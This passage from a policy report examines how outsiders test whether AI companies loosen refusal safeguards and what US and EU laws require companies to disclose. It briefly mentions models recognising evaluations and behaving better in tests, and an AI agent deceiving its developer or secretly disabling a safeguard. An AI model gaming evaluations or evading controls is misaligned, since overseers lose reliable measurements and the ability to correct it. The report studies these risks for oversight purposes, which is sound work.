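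Kaplan's results on refusals are less precise. With reasoning on, the original Qwen refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the copy trained on correct advice 78.6%, and the copy trained on harmful advice 62.3%. But with only 35 questions, the test could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, so it would usually miss a fall from 95% to 90%. Still, it is worrying that in one unplanned comparison, with reasoning off, training on *correct* medical advice lowered Qwen's refusals by 31 points. If that holds for larger models, a company could weaken refusals with an update that has nothing to do with safety.

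Kaplan did not test closed models or real company updates, so the figures may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, though the method would, except for the internal measurements, which require access to the weights.

### Following up an alarm

When a test suggests that protection has weakened, the group first reads the replies whose scores changed, to rule out scoring errors. It then repeats the test the same day, ideally with new prompts, and checks the replies to the harmless prompts and ordinary questions.

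Next, the group tries to find which layer changed. If refusals fall on a pinned snapshot but a method such as B3IT detects no change in the model, that points to a classifier or another part of the system around the model. If refusals fall in the app but not through the API, the cause is more likely the app's own instructions or filters. The group can then ask the company, which may have an innocent explanation. If the finding still holds after these checks, it is *measured* evidence that protection has loosened, even if the company never explains it.

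### What can defeat the tests

A company can block a tester's specific prompts without fixing the weakness they expose. It sees every prompt sent to its servers, so a tester's prompts are secret only until they are first used. The company may end up blocking them without meaning to cheat, since staff who find harmful requests in the logs may reasonably add them to the next round of training.

The best defence is to mix old and new prompts. Abbas and colleagues also recommend testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. The group could write all its prompts in advance and assign them to dates at random, so that later ones are no harder than earlier ones. If it tests 432 prompts a month and replaces a quarter each time, it needs about 1,600 a year and can still compare results on most of the same prompts from one month to the next. If refusals held steady on old prompts but fell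 on new ones, that would suggest the company had patched the old ones. One month's 108 new prompts would reveal only a large gap, so the group would have to combine several months' results to detect a smaller one.

Models can also recognise tests. According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. AI judges rated Kaplan's own questions 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, though results for the most test-like questions changed no less than results for the others. A constant tendency to behave better in tests does limited harm to a comparison over time, because it affects both dates. But a new version that is better at spotting tests could look safer while treating real users worse. Prompts modelled on real conversations reduce this risk but can't remove it.

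Testing only through the API leaves out the app, and Kirgis and colleagues measured quite different behaviour between the two. Copying 432 prompts into an app by hand at one a minute takes more than seven hours, so a group might test the app quarterly and use the API for its other tests.

Long conversations are even harder to test. If each of 432 test conversations lasts 20 turns, the group has to send 8,640 messages per round. The simulated user also reacts to the model's replies, so two conversations with the same opening soon diverge, which makes pairing them less effective. The group can send fewer messages by replaying fixed conversation histories and testing only the next reply, but this misses problems that depend on how the model's earlier replies shape the conversation.

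Finally, a product may treat accounts differently. An account that sends hundreds of harmful prompts a month, for instance, is a natural candidate for GPT-6 Astra's stricter refusal boundary. The tester might then record a tightening that ordinary users never experienced. Spreading the prompts over many test accounts, some registered to teenagers and some to adults, would help with this and with detecting trials. If a company gives a weaker filter to a random 10% of accounts, a tester needs 29 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one is in the trial. But the company could close such accounts, and many terms of service restrict benchmarking, which adds to the legal risk.

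### Incident reports, auditors and logs

User reports cover what scripted tests handle worst, such as months of personal conversation with the chatbot's memory switched on. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, although OpenAI's release tests had not measured it. But testers can't calculate a failure rate from these reports because nobody knows how many similar conversations went well, so the reports are most useful as a source of new test prompts.

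An auditor with access to the company's systems could run the same prompts through the old and new filters on the same afternoon, which would remove most of the uncertainty about servers, accounts and dates. The company would not need to publish the prompts, so the auditor could include ones too dangerous for an outside group to circulate. Kaplan, for example, left chemical and biological weapons out of the harmful requests. Of the remedies discussed here, only auditor access seems adequate for filters on those subjects. An annual audit could still miss a filter that the company loosened in March and restored in June, unless the auditor also saw a record of every change.

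Outsiders can show that a filter now misses 10% of their harmful test prompts instead of 5%, but they can't tell whether real users sent ten such requests that month or ten thousand. Only the company's own records could show when a change reached each group of users, how many people it affected, and whether staff knew what it would do.

Logs would not directly identify the harmful requests a filter missed, because the filter did not flag them. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests, on average, to find one. A company that wants to know its filter's miss rate therefore also has to write harmful prompts and test its product with them.

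## When must a company disclose a loosened safeguard?

Outside researchers could use a company's own records to answer many of the questions that their tests leave open, but few laws require the company to publish those records. The newest rules on advanced AI mostly concern catastrophic risks and the documents in which companies explain how they manage those risks. A company can often loosen a filter, edit a system prompt or remove a warning without having to tell the public.

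### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much of the same wording and take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), limits "catastrophic" to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. Missing medical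 disclaimers, sexualised pictures and the suicide of one teenager fall outside that definition.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Material change to the framework | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
| New or "substantially modified" model | Publish a transparency report by release | Same | Same |
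| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's law that closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

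### The framework and the product

The 30-day notice rule requires a company to publish changes to its written framework, even if its products stay the same. If the company loosens a filter that the framework never mentions, it has nothing to announce under this rule. DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so the company is the first to judge whether a rewrite counts as one.

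The transparency report requirement applies more directly to the product. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. But under all three laws, large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. The laws also define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company could plausibly argue that a separate classifier isn't part of the model.

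Even when a report is due, it might not reveal a loosened safeguard. It must include the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but no developer has to list which safeguards changed since the previous version.

The duty to follow the framework has more force. If a company promises a filter of a certain strength in its framework, it breaks the law by weakening the filter below that level, whether or not it announces the change. Anthropic, for example, promises to keep its biological and chemical classifiers at least as robust as an earlier generation. The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or more vaguely.

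All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company could violate these laws by claiming its biology filter was unchanged after weakening it, but probably not by saying nothing. The laws also don't expressly require a company to correct an old risk report that a later change has made outdated.

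### Incidents and audits

Under California's SB 53, loosening a filter is not a "critical safety incident". Nearly all the incidents SB 53 lists involve actual harm, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that amendments had narrowed some categories to require it. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have to report an AI agent that secretly disabled a safeguard, but not a manager who did so.

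The public would learn little from the reports anyway, because they are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information about them, once a year from January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's 72-hour deadline as considerably shorter than California's, but the shorter deadline doesn't add to the incidents that companies must report.

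Illinois's audits could reveal more. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and reports any material deviation from the law's requirements along with the company's reasons. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

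An auditor could therefore discover that a company had weakened a filter its framework promised to maintain. But the audit checks compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to test whether every filter works as well as it did at launch. The auditor must also assess the company's "internal controls", a term that DLA Piper (2026) observes the Act doesn't define. A sensible reading would include who can change a live classifier and how changes are recorded.

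An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law does not require audits.

New York has the simplest way to create a real duty to notify the public. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office that enforces it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require a public log of changes to safeguards, at least those related to catastrophic risk, without a new law.

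### Self-harm rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243 deals with more ordinary harms from companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots and some others, but a general assistant with a memory, such as ChatGPT, could plausibly fall within it.

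The bill attracted more attention after Adam Raine's death and the leak of Meta's chatbot rules, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, the day before Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) forbids operators to run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Under the protocol, they must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and they must publish details of the protocol on their website. The law doesn't specify how much detail, or require operators to announce changes or keep old versions online. If a company weakened its protocol and updated the page the same day, it could meet the publication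 duty without anyone noticing the change, unless an archive had saved the earlier text.

SB 243 sets a minimum for some safeguards, and a company cannot lawfully go below it even if it gives notice. By default, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Meta's old rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, which are milder than either of those outputs, so the law might not have prohibited them.

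From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and California will publish the data. These counts will be a poor way to detect weakened safeguards. Suppose a company normally issues 10,000 referrals a month and a change on November 1 cuts that in half. Its annual total would fall by only about 8%, from 120,000 to 110,000, and modest growth in users could offset the drop completely. A lower count could also mean that fewer users were in crisis.

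SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Under the three frontier laws, only the state can sue to enforce these duties.

### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. On the Act's original timetable, the European Commission's power to fine these providers began on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, far more than any single penalty under the American laws.

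Companies can show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to update a model's safety report if they have reason to believe that the report's justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Loosening a biology filter could meet that test if the report had relied on the filter. The code therefore comes closer to imposing a duty about the deployed product than SB 53 does, because SB 53's notice requirement is about frameworks.

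California requires public reports, while the EU's similar disclosures go directly to the authorities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An EU regulator might therefore know about a weakened filter when the people using it don't.

Abraham and Bucknall also criticise the EU rules for relying on words such as "material" and "substantial" without clear behavioural thresholds. The Commission has suggested a computing-power threshold for "substantial modification", but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. Raising the score at which a filter blocks a request or deleting a line from a system prompt takes almost no computing power, so neither change would come close to the threshold.

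### Would these rules have caught past changes?

The table shows how the rules now in force, and those starting in 2027 and 2028, would apply to some of the best-documented changes. Courts and regulators may read the laws differently.

| Change | Would the company have to tell the public? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removes ChatGPT's orange warning boxes | No |
| GPT-4o stops adding medical disclaimers | No |
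| OpenAI replaces its rule on refusing self-harm requests | Perhaps. SB 243 could require details of the current protocol, but not a notice of what changed |
| An update makes GPT-4o flatter its users | Perhaps, if GPT-4o is large enough to count and the update was "substantial". The report need not mention flattery |
| Meta permits romantic conversations with children | Probably not |
| Anthropic loosens Fable 5's biology filter | Probably not, unless it changed or broke Anthropic's framework |

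Of the six cases, only Anthropic's change squarely concerns a catastrophic risk, and even there the duty to disclose is doubtful. Anthropic announced the change anyway. The laws don't cover most of the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. Grok's editing of pictures of real people was scrutinized under privacy law and rules on illegal content instead.

### Lawsuits, inquiries and whistleblowers

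Even when no law requires notice, a change may become public through a lawsuit. In discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other, plaintiffs can ask for test results, internal messages and the date a change reached users. The Raine family's lawyers could use discovery to support claims they now make only "on information and belief". But discovery happens after someone has allegedly been harmed, many cases settle before trial, and a judge can seal the documents.

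Consumer-protection agencies can investigate before a victim sues. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots before and after release. It used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could show which protections weakened after launch, though the public may see only a summary. The agency can also act against deceptive claims, so a company that removes an advertised safeguard has a reason to correct the advertisement. Canada's privacy commissioner has also used investigative powers to examine Grok's image tools.

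Insiders may be the first to disclose a loosened safeguard. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter complaining that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier AI bill. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Illinois's law has similar protections, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

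This protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. For example, an engineer who maintains a biology filter could safely tell California's attorney general that the company had dangerously weakened it. Leaks to the press are not covered, so someone who gave Reuters a rulebook permitting romantic chats with children would have to rely on other laws.

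### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each tied to its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in scores on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
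| Drift | Replies to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold, although the model's name stays the same | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, router, tool, retrieval system, tokenizer or computing budget | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

The component trigger fills the largest gap in current laws because it applies even when the model's weights stay the same. It also leaves the company little room for judgement, since staff know when they have edited a prompt. But its list of components omits on-screen warnings, parental controls and age limits, so regulators would have to add them to cover a change like the removal of the orange boxes.

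The proposal also includes a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith for research, auditing or governance. It is needed because most of the companies on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard have terms that could restrict such testing. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. If they had to identify themselves to the company before they finished testing, it could treat their accounts differently from everyone else's. A strict ban on commercial purposes could also exclude professional auditors, who charge for their work.

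### One classifier change under the proposal

Suppose a company raises the score at which its biology filter blocks a request, without changing the model. On a fixed set of harmful prompts, the filter's block rate falls from 95% to 90%. Suppose also that regulators have set the capability trigger at a three-percentage-point fall. These numbers are invented because Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the thresholds.

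The component trigger applies as soon as the company changes the setting, and an entry appears in the public log. The drift trigger probably doesn't apply. If 1% of the prompts in a broad test concern biology and the new setting alters 10% of the replies to them, only 0.1% of all replies change. The capability trigger applies because the five-point change exceeds the three-point threshold, so the company has to evaluate the system again.

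Suppose the company had instead trained a better classifier that still blocked 95% of harmful prompts but blocked far fewer harmless ones. Only the component trigger would apply. The public log could have the same entry in both cases, such as "biology classifier updated" and a date. The log would be much more useful if each entry also gave the share of harmful prompts missed and of harmless prompts blocked, before and after the change.

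Under the proposal, Anthropic would have had to compare Fable 5's refusals before and after the August update to find out whether the capability trigger applied. That comparison would have produced the miss rates that its announcement left out. The rates might still not have become public, because the EU's rules allow a full evaluation to go only to regulators.

### The case against mandatory notice

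Publicly disclosing that a safeguard has been loosened could help attackers. Someone who failed to get past a biology filter in July would know to try again after reading that the company loosened it in August. Anthropic hid Fable 5's safeguard on AI development for a similar reason.

This is a good reason to leave some details out of a notice, but a weaker reason to publish nothing. Determined attackers can easily retry their prompts every week, while a hospital or school that relies on the filter has no reason to check. The state laws already allow a compromise for other documents. A developer may redact what it must to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets, but it has to describe the kind of information it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. If a company weakens a safeguard by accident, it could notify regulators at once and the public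 after the repair.

Companies can also object that they change their systems constantly. Ten small edits a day would add 3,650 entries a year to a public log, and readers could easily miss the one that mattered. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist the extra cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility, but reply that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already follow formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. Abraham and Bucknall don't claim that AI carries the same risks as those products.

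A company could automate most of the logging, because it needs an internal record of its changes to undo a bad one. Illinois already requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, and a machine-readable log would let watchdogs filter out trivial entries. Testing each change takes more resources than logging it. A company could reasonably run a short safety test on every edit and reserve the full evaluation for edits that fail it.

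Fixed thresholds are easy to game. If a company had to disclose only a drop of three points or more from one version to the next, it could lower its refusal rate by two points a month for five months, from 95% to 85%, without disclosing anything. Comparing each version with the launch version as well as its predecessor would prevent this. A company could also train its system to do well on the fixed test while protection weakened elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving trusted outsiders private ones, but concede that this would only reduce the problem.

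The hardest changes to cover are those the company itself hasn't noticed. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it launched its flattering GPT-4o update. A component log could have recorded that OpenAI had retrained the model and changed how it used memory, which would have given outsiders a date and a reason to look. But the capability trigger would have caught the flattery only if someone had already thought to test for it.
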